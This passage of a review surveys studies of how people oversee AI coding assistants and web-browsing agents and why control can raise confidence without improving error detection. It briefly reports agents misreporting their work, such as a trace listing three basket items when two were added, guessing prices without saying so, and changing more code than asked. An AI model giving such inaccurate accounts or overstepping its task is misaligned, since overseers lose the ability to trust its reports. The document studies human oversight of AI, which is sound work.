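This method depends on disagreement between the programs. If the only candidates were the two versions above, `Hello_world` would score 1 and `aa_bb_cc`, which both versions accept, would score 0. TiCoder would ask about `Hello_world`, discard version 1 and keep version 2, which is still wrong. Repeating a question to a chatbot likewise fails to reveal an error that appears in every answer.

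In the experiment, 15 programmers each did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Each task had four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants had to find the correct program or report that there was none, and they could run the code. One version of the assistant showed all five programs. Another first asked users to approve or reject two AI-written tests, and the third showed only the test inputs and asked users for the correct outputs.

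| Average result | All five programs | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved participants' judgement (p = 0.001), but supplying the outputs did not. Both significantly reduced workload, while the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Participants couldn't edit the programs, so the task measured their judgement separately from their skill at repairing code. Fakhoury and colleagues didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, and don't report confidence separately for right and wrong choices.

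The tests helped in two ways that this study can't separate. They gave people examples to reason with, and they removed one or two faulty programs, leaving three or four to choose from. A random guess would be right 20% of the time with five programs and 33% with three, so better odds of guessing correctly can't explain the whole gain. But the shorter list also left people with less code to read, and they may have read it more carefully.

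People judged the tests well when they saw a proposed output. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a 3 if the AI had suggested it. A wrong verdict makes TiCoder discard all the correct programs.

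They also simulated a user who always answered correctly. After one answer from this user, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right for 82% of the problems in one Python set, up from 67%. Real users will sometimes answer wrongly, so this is an upper limit on how much the final code would improve. The simulation also doesn't measure how well people detect errors.

### Watching the values as the code runs

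A programmer can also look inside a program while it runs, usually by adding commands that print intermediate results. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested an editor that automatically displays these results next to each line and updates them whenever the user changes the code. This is mainly an inspection control, although users can also edit the code and see the effect immediately.

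Eight participants had live values, and nine had to run the code and read its output. For each of two tasks, everyone saw the same five AI suggestions and had ten minutes. In one task, all five suggestions were wrong. That task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and, if several pairs tied, to return the first alphabetically.

Three of the nine people without live values accepted a program that broke ties incorrectly, compared with none of the eight who had live values. One of the three never ran the code, and another relied on a code comment that incorrectly described the tie-breaking as alphabetical. Five of the eight people with live values found the problem by noticing that two pairs had the same count. They could see this only because the sample string contained a tie.

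The second task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were right. Three people without live values ran out of time before deciding which suggestions worked, while everyone with live values decided in time. Neither task's result is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.206 for each). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But this count combines two kinds of failure and was not part of the original analysis, so it is only weak evidence.

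Live values didn't seem to make people overconfident. On the letter-pair task, where every suggestion was wrong, the median participant with live values was neutral about whether the final program would work on new inputs, while the median participant without them agreed that it would. This difference could also be due to chance, but it's in the direction we would expect if live values helped people tell correct code from incorrect code.

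Some people with live values recognised the mistake but ran out of time while fixing it, and they felt less successful as a result. A study that counted only finished programs would not have recorded that they had caught it.

### Editing the AI's assumptions

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that let people edit the assumptions and steps behind an analysis, rather than answer questions about examples as TiCoder's users do. In the phase-by-phase tool, the AI lists its assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code, and the user can edit each before going on. In the step-by-step tool, the AI divides the task into smaller goals, each with its own editable assumptions and code. The study compared both tools with an ordinary chatbot that solved the whole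 task at once and accepted follow-up prompts.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did six tasks each, two with each tool. The researchers chose tasks that the AI, working without help, had failed in all ten trial runs, and each task involved two known problems. For example, when asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, the AI overlooked some of the company's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings. Participants knew they were supposed to find such mistakes. If they reported success while a problem remained, the experimenter gave them a hint and they carried on.

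| Out of 36 tasks with each tool | Chatbot | Phase by phase | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of success with a problem remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed in 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

People felt significantly more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to intervene and to verify the results. But they reported success too early only slightly less often, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). If the true rates were 13 in 36 and 8 in 36, researchers would need about 160 tasks with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study therefore doesn't rule out a real improvement in detection, but it found a clear improvement only in how people felt.

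Task success would have been a misleading measure of how well participants caught mistakes. They completed 101 of the 108 tasks, but some did so only after the experimenter told them about a mistake they had missed, which wouldn't happen outside the laboratory.

Participants' comments suggest that being able to edit can lead people to check either more or less. One said that editable assumptions made them more critical, while fixed ones encouraged them to go along with the AI. Another "felt less need for validation" because they had inspected each step. Some used steering to check the AI's work, for instance by adding a step that displayed part of the data so they could check it by hand. Most edits are only meant to change the result, but this kind could help people detect errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues didn't test such edits separately. The editable tools also let people change the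 code and ask side questions, so we can't attribute the results to any one feature.

### When the AI also writes the tests

Suppose the AI misinterpreted the request and wrote the underscore function to accept `aa_bb_cc`, which it should reject. If the programmer asks for tests, the AI may include one whose expected result is that the function accepts this string, and the faulty function will pass. Running the test shows what the code does, but the expected result repeats the original mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that tests stop being independent evidence when an AI writes both the code and the tests, because users then have to check whether the tests match what they wanted.

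Programmers may not be good at judging AI-written assertions, which are statements in code that should always hold when a program works properly. For a function that returns the elements two lists share, an assertion might require every returned element to appear in both lists. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten functions each, along with an AI-written assertion for each function. The programmers could assume the functions were correct and had to judge whether the assertions were.

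Participants caught 49% of the wrong assertions and incorrectly flagged 26% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong assertions, so it was little help in identifying the ones they had misjudged.

Most of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English. Explanations didn't improve judgement overall, and inaccurate or incomplete ones led to worse judgements than accurate ones. People were more confident with these poor explanations than with none (4.25 against 3.99). Kaufman and colleagues watched ten more programmers think aloud and found that they often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. People can miss a wrong assertion this way if each part sounds right. For example, one assertion was meant to compare numbers at different positions in a list but compared only numbers with different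 values, so it skipped any number that appeared twice.

TiCoder's users did much better when asked about specific examples, such as whether `Hello_world` should pass. One input and one output may be easier to judge than a rule about every input. But the tasks and participants differed, and TiCoder's users judged only a handful of tests.

Even valid tests may miss most faults. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), AI-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code, even after the researchers had corrected the tests and supplied inputs that triggered the faults. Suppose a program has an 80% chance of being right before testing, and right programs always pass. If 70% of faulty programs also pass, a pass raises the chance that the program is right only to about 85%, while a failure shows that it is faulty.

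*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that AI-written tests tend to focus on the mistakes that models typically make, and that they missed far more faults in code written by people than in code written by AI. This is partly reassuring for someone checking an AI's code, but it doesn't help if the AI has misunderstood what that person wants.

### Reviewing an agent's code

Coding agents often write the code, run the tests and fix the failures before the programmer sees anything, so the programmer may see passing tests whether or not the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice in this situation. Thirty-six participants did Python tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defective code. Some defects made the final checks fail, while silent defects did not.

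Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Many had checked the code, but their checks were too generic to reveal the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Running code helps only if programmers run it in a way that would make correct and incorrect code behave differently, and then recognise the difference.

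Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that even long exchanges could be mindless when the follow-ups were mostly replies such as "this did not work, fix this". Re-prompts of that kind respond to problems that are already visible, so they won't help with bugs that cause no obvious failure.

Programmers who let an agent write their code may also understand it less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that wrote the code for a web development task with a chatbot whose users wrote it themselves. The agent raised productivity but harmed understanding. Among the agent's users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but did worse on questions about how it worked. Someone who doesn't know how a program works will probably find it harder to think of an input that might break it.

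Another AI can take over some of the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI review agents on real bugs that people had found in proposed code changes. The agents could explore the code and experiment with it. In its first five comments, the best agent identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. The second figure is encouraging because those bugs had already got past any human review. However, the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found, and it doesn't measure whether programmers act on the right comments and ignore the wrong ones.

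Much of the evidence on how developers steer coding agents in everyday work is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, half of them daily. Of the respondents, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the developer asked for (51%).

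In the survey, 65% of developers also wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when their instructions were ambiguous. The survey didn't test whether these check-ins make developers more likely to spot mistakes. The reasons given for intervening are similarly limited as evidence, because developers can report only the problems they noticed.

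When reviewing the finished code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% read the changed lines, while 38% relied on automated tests. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Many developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code paid less attention to what the agent did while writing it. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of its code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. Some of these actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing or testing that code may not reveal the harm.

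## Can people catch an AI agent's errors by editing its plan or stepping in?

Agents that browse the web can also make mistakes that the finished work doesn't reveal. For example, a user who receives a price can't tell from it which pages the agent read or what it guessed. Designers therefore let people see and change an agent's work before, during and after a run. But users have to notice an error before steering can fix it, and they will let an agent carry on if everything looks normal, even when they can stop it at any moment.

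### The controls of a web-browsing agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that combines many of these controls. The prototype browses websites, runs code and works with files. Suppose the woman planning her weekend in Lisbon asks it to buy two tickets for the castle.

Magentic-UI first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain English. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, and the agent doesn't begin until the user accepts the plan. This process, called co-planning, is most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer's website officially sells it.

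While the agent works, she can watch its browser live. She can pause the agent, type a correction, or take control by clicking in the browser herself. The agent can also ask her for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first so that it interrupts her as little as possible.

The agent needs her approval for some actions. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), never irreversible (such as scrolling) or possibly irreversible (such as clicking a button). Actions that are always irreversible need approval, and those that are never irreversible don't. For the rest, a separate language model determines whether approval is needed. These approvals can prevent an unwanted purchase, but they aren't designed to catch factual errors. Misreading the castle's opening hours isn't an irreversible action, so she may not see a request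 until it is time to pay, and that request will be about the payment rather than the hours.

When the job is finished, she can ask follow-up questions or read the trace, a record of the agent's steps with its reasons and screenshots.

### Missing errors with every control available

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had all the controls above and ran three tasks at once.

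| Task | Completed attempts | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task involved two adults, two young children and four visits a year. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then asked for the resident price, but the agent didn't provide it.

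In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The trace recorded three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. During the aquarium task, another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The study had no comparison group without the controls, so the controls may have prevented other errors. Participants also ran three tasks at once, which made it harder to pay attention to any of them. However, they said they would want to use such an agent this way, because it was slow and they would rather do something else while it worked.

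### Editing the plan and approving each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people who had such controls with people who didn't. The analysis covers 248 people, recruited online, who did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out, turning each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved.

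Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could control actions, 114 intervened at least once.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that the researchers had given full marks or distrusted one with a lower score. Trust in the execution was calibrated if a participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

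| Average across the six tasks | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The last row also leaves out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse, so it may overstate how well the groups that could edit did. Giving participants control had clearer effects on individual tasks, both good and bad.

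| Correct results by task | Original plan | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set weekday alarms | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
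| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the agent's plan put both trades into one step, but each step became one action, so the agent would make only one trade. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit the plan could fix the problem by splitting the step, but no more than 13% of them ended with a correct result. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and editing significantly lowered the success rate. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who controlled its actions could correct this and succeeded significantly more often, but over three quarters of their trips were still wrong.

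In the currency task, the missing trade was apparently much easier to see once the agent had started work. Nobody without access to the plan could prevent the failure, so distrust was always the right response for them. Only 11% of people with no control and 20% of those who controlled actions distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the execution. By then nobody could add a step to the plan, so those who controlled actions still had a success rate of 0%.

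People were poor at judging plans by reading them. Across the six tasks, participants who couldn't edit the plan distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, a d′ of 0. But this comparison makes them look somewhat worse than they were. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it led to a correct result 78% of the time without human control, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it always failed, and at least 80% of people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

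People who could edit plans were significantly less confident about the plans than people with no control, and those who controlled actions were less confident about the execution. This counts against the idea that any steering control makes people more confident, although the study doesn't report confidence separately for correct and mistaken judgements. Having control also increased people's workload. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

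### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Dark patterns are designs that trick or pressure people into a choice, such as a box for sharing personal data that is already ticked. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people used eight of the sites on their own and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight.

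The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed. They could not take over the browser or correct the agent in any other way.

On average, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising Operator. They did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 patterns, worse on two and equally well on four. But much of the improvement may have come from Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five better show what the supervisors added.

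| Avoided the dark pattern | Alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Account registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. The results suggest that pausing to ask the user can help with some tricks. Participants almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to confirm it, but otherwise they tended to accept what it did unless something unexpected happened.

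People could avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. Supervisors often ended a task because the agent had done something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The study counted this as a success if it meant they avoided the dark pattern. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study couldn't measure false alarms, and someone who stopped the agent at the slightest doubt would have scored well. Participants reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns when they supervised. They said they had noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

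One reason was that participants looked mainly at what the agent had chosen. One who watched it select a product said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted its choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and realised that the bags might be too small. The display showed the agent's text on one side and its browser on the other. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions, and 13 said they had to guess the reasons for the agent's choices. Working out what the agent was doing left them with less attention for problems with the page.

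### Reading the trace afterwards

People who don't want to watch an agent can check its work afterwards. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarise a finished trace, using runs of Magentic-UI with GPT-4o. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A citation design gave a short written summary with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had met. In the aquarium example, one assumption might be that the family will bring no guests.

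Each of the 12 participants checked three results with each design, two wrong and one right. They could also open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong results | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Accuracy on right results | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per result | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The accuracy figures for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. Each design came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation design. They may have caught more errors because the specification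 led them to ask better questions, or because it left them unsure enough to look further.

Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, since a box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. Several people valued the list of assumptions because it showed where the agent could have chosen differently. One also liked that the specification showed what the agent could not find.

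The third study compared the ordinary Magentic-UI trace with a redesigned one that built on the specification. The new version added a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, along with the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four results with each version, two right and two wrong, all from GPT-5 runs. They had about five minutes per result and could browse the web freely. The study tested only inspection, because the researchers had removed the chat, the live browser and every other way to steer the agent.

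Accuracy was 77.1% with the redesign and 72.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twelve people each judged four results per version, giving 48 verdicts per version, 24 of them on wrong results. The reported averages therefore correspond to 37 correct verdicts with the redesign and 35 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report how many errors people caught.

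The published results for the redesign include no cases of someone rejecting a right result, so people must have accepted all 24 right results. That leaves 37 − 24 = 13 errors caught. With the ordinary trace, confidence ratings for rejected right results had a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. People must then have accepted 22 right results, which again leaves 35 − 22 = 13 errors caught. The reported confidence averages also fit these counts.

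| Counts are reconstructed, averages are reported | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right results rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

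The catch rate was 54% with both versions, and all of the gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. With the usual correction for small counts, discrimination (d′) rises from about 1.4 to 2.2, but that increase depends on those two verdicts and is only about as large as its standard error. The study can't rule out a real improvement in discrimination, but it gives no evidence that people caught more errors.

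With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a result were much surer when it was right than when it was wrong. They were about equally sure in both cases with the redesign, so their confidence ratings would have been almost no help in deciding which accepted results to recheck. The rise in confidence from 3.64 to 4.82 is based on 11 verdicts with each version, and its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero.

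The redesign's green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers prepared the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly showed a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the two versions. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

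### Longer jobs to check

Better displays can make a long trace easier to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several agents at once. The dashboard separates an agent's reasoning from its actions, shows how long each stage took and previews the files the agent produced. Users can interrupt an agent, change its task or switch it to another model.

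Eight people answered questions about traces from research tasks, using AgentGUI for one trace and an existing dashboard for another. AgentGUI reduced the average time per question from 145 seconds to 90 and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%, although one very low score with the existing dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gain. Each trace had 14 or 15 questions, so answering them all with AgentGUI would take about 22 minutes.

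Participants answered factual questions, such as how the agent had spent its time, with guidance on where to look. They didn't have to judge whether the agent's work was right. Finding a step quickly should help someone who already suspects it, but a reviewer also has to decide which steps to suspect. Zhao and colleagues didn't test people steering live agents either. They tested an automated manager, a language model that audits an agent's work and sends it back with corrections. One audit raised a small model's task completion rate from 44% to 78%, but the scoring program only checked that the required files existed.

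The jobs people give agents are also getting longer. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

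An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A reviewer still has good reason to check the result of a task that long, because the agent fails half the time.

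These figures measure how long the work would take a person, not how long checking it would take. METR's 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, so a reviewer with a good test might need only minutes. Without one, the reviewer has to rely on the trace or redo the work. Many participants in the third Magentic-UI study could practically redo the work, with about five minutes per result, but redoing a 27-hour task would take a skilled person more than three working days.

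## Why can control raise confidence without improving detection?

People who used the redesigned Magentic-UI trace caught no more errors than people with the ordinary trace, but they were more confident in the wrong results they accepted. Controls don't always have this effect. Pathologists using SMILY's refinement tools were no more confident in their diagnoses, and people who could edit an agent's plan were less confident in it. An explanation of false confidence should therefore predict when it will appear. Psychology offers four possible explanations. People may overestimate what their own choices achieve, accept an output more readily because they could change it, think they understand something because they can follow an explanation of it, or look mainly for evidence that agrees with them.

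### Feeling in control

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defines the illusion as an expectation of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant." In the best-known experiment, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), office workers each paid $1 for a lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven chose their ticket, and the other 26 received one matched to a chooser's. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back at a price the workers named. The choosers were more reluctant to sell, although choosing a player couldn't improve their odds. Users might likewise think an AI's answer is more likely to be right simply because they adjusted it.

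Langer's lottery result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people who chose their ticket may have liked the footballer on it more, or expected to regret selling it if it won. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Control* (2015) reports that Kühberger and colleagues tried four times in 1995 to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, without success.

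Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first seven, which used lotteries, people who chose their own numbers or colours felt no more likely to win than people who didn't. In a later experiment, when every number had the same odds, people bet $0.18 on average whether or not they had chosen their number. When the odds differed and choosers could pick the best number, choosing raised the average bet from $0.20 to $0.25. People bet more when choosing could improve their odds, so a user who feels more confident after steering an AI may have good reason to.

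In a few experiments, choosers did give slightly higher odds. When one of three boxes held a prize, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance of holding the prize on average, compared with 32.1% among people who received a box at random. But choosing may only have revealed what some people already believed. Suppose 30 of 300 players think from the start that the middle box has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, while the remaining players think all three are equally likely. If everyone chooses, all 30 take the middle box, and the average estimate for people's own boxes is 36%. If a computer assigns the boxes, only about 10 of the 30 get the middle one, and the average is 33%, even though nobody has changed their mind in either case. The experiments fit this explanation, because the highest estimate people gave to any box was no greater after choosing than after an assignment.

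In a steering study, someone who edits an AI's plan may feel sure of the result because they already thought they knew better than the AI. To find out whether editing made them surer, researchers need to have them rate their confidence before and after the edit.

### Controls that do nothing

Lottery players know that the draw is random, but people using software often can't tell whether a control has worked. Researchers can therefore test people with placebo controls, which don't work as labeled. In a 2018 paper also called *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues tested such controls on social media feeds. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

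A later study by some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 people in the United States browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that shuffled the feed, some had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and the rest had no control. In the 2018 study, a placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest estimated difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

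One reason is that only 28% of people with the placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues found little sign that the swap button or an unused slider had any effect, so the small benefit probably came from people expecting the slider to improve the feed. But people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Satisfaction with a feed has no right answer, so neither study measured whether people became too sure of a mistaken verdict.

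Expectations can lower opinions too. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let people choose between a chatbot rated five stars for performance and one rated three, though both ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. In the group that also saw energy ratings, 68 people picked the three-star chatbot and 105 picked the other. Those with the three-star chatbot were less satisfied (a median rating of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and thought its answers were worse. People chose their own chatbot, so the stars may not explain all of the difference, but choosing a tool doesn't guarantee that people will think well of it.

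### Accepting what one could change

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) studied whether people will use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would still improve their results. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) summarizes their work as showing that even a little control over the output makes people less reluctant to use an algorithm. It also describes a tool by Parra and Brusilovsky that recommends academic papers. People who could adjust the tool's weights found the same recommendations more relevant, and they tended to accept recommendations right after adjusting the weights.

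Accepting more outputs is useful if the algorithm forecasts better than its users. But being allowed to modify a forecast gives people no information about whether it is right, so we would expect them to reject fewer right outputs and fewer wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion for calling an output wrong rises, while d′, their ability to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, stays the same. People could also accept an output more readily without thinking it more accurate, for instance because they feel it is partly theirs.

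### Feeling that one understands

Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices worked. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. They had apparently mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works.

An AI's explanation could produce the same mistake. Someone who reads that an AI refused a loan because of the applicant's credit history may feel they understand the decision, but have no idea how the AI weighed credit history against income, or whether it weighed them sensibly. Tools that let users explore an explanation might strengthen the feeling of understanding, since each click gives them something else they can follow.

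### Looking for agreement

Confirmation bias can mislead people even when they are trying to test a belief. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Each set followed Wason's rule, so they grew confident and announced the wrong answer. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and trying 1, 2, 7 would have exposed the mistake.

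Steering makes it easy to run tests of this kind. If the woman planning her weekend in Lisbon believes the castle is open on Monday, she might ask what to see there that day. The assistant lists the towers and the view, and she feels more confident. But it would probably have produced the same list if the castle were closed. Pathologists using SMILY's sliders face a similar risk.

### Telling the explanations apart

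All of these explanations predict that some users will accept wrong outputs too readily, so evidence of overreliance alone is not enough to distinguish between them. Each explanation also makes a more specific prediction.

| Explanation | Source of the change | Result that would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Having acted on the output | A control that secretly does nothing raises confidence as much as a working one |
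| Acceptance through modification | Being able to change the output | People accept it more often without rating it more accurate |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Having followed an explanation | Confidence falls when people must write out how the AI reached its answer |
| Confirmation bias in testing | Having run tests that were likely to agree | Confidence falls when someone else picks the tests at random |

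Researchers could test two of these explanations at once by adapting Langer's matched tickets. One person would question an AI freely, and a second person would read the same questions and replies. If one-sided questions are the cause, the second person should be misled as well. If only the person who asked them becomes too sure, the cause is more likely to be the feeling of control or a bias in how that person reads the replies. More than one explanation may apply, as when a user asks one-sided questions and receives fluent explanations in return.

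### Five ways to explain a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; XAI means explainable AI) tested whether people judge AI advice better when they can explore the reasons for it. 306 people each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. They answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

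One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard with five tools that showed, for example, which facts had most affected the prediction, or what the AI would predict if the applicant's details were different. Two groups used the same tools through a scripted chat, and one version of the chat directed people to the three facts they had relied on most in their first answer. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the tools and put the results into prose. The tools let people choose what to explore but did not change the prediction for the real applicant, so they are inspection controls.

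| | RSR | RAIR | Final accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 30% | 24% | 22 min |
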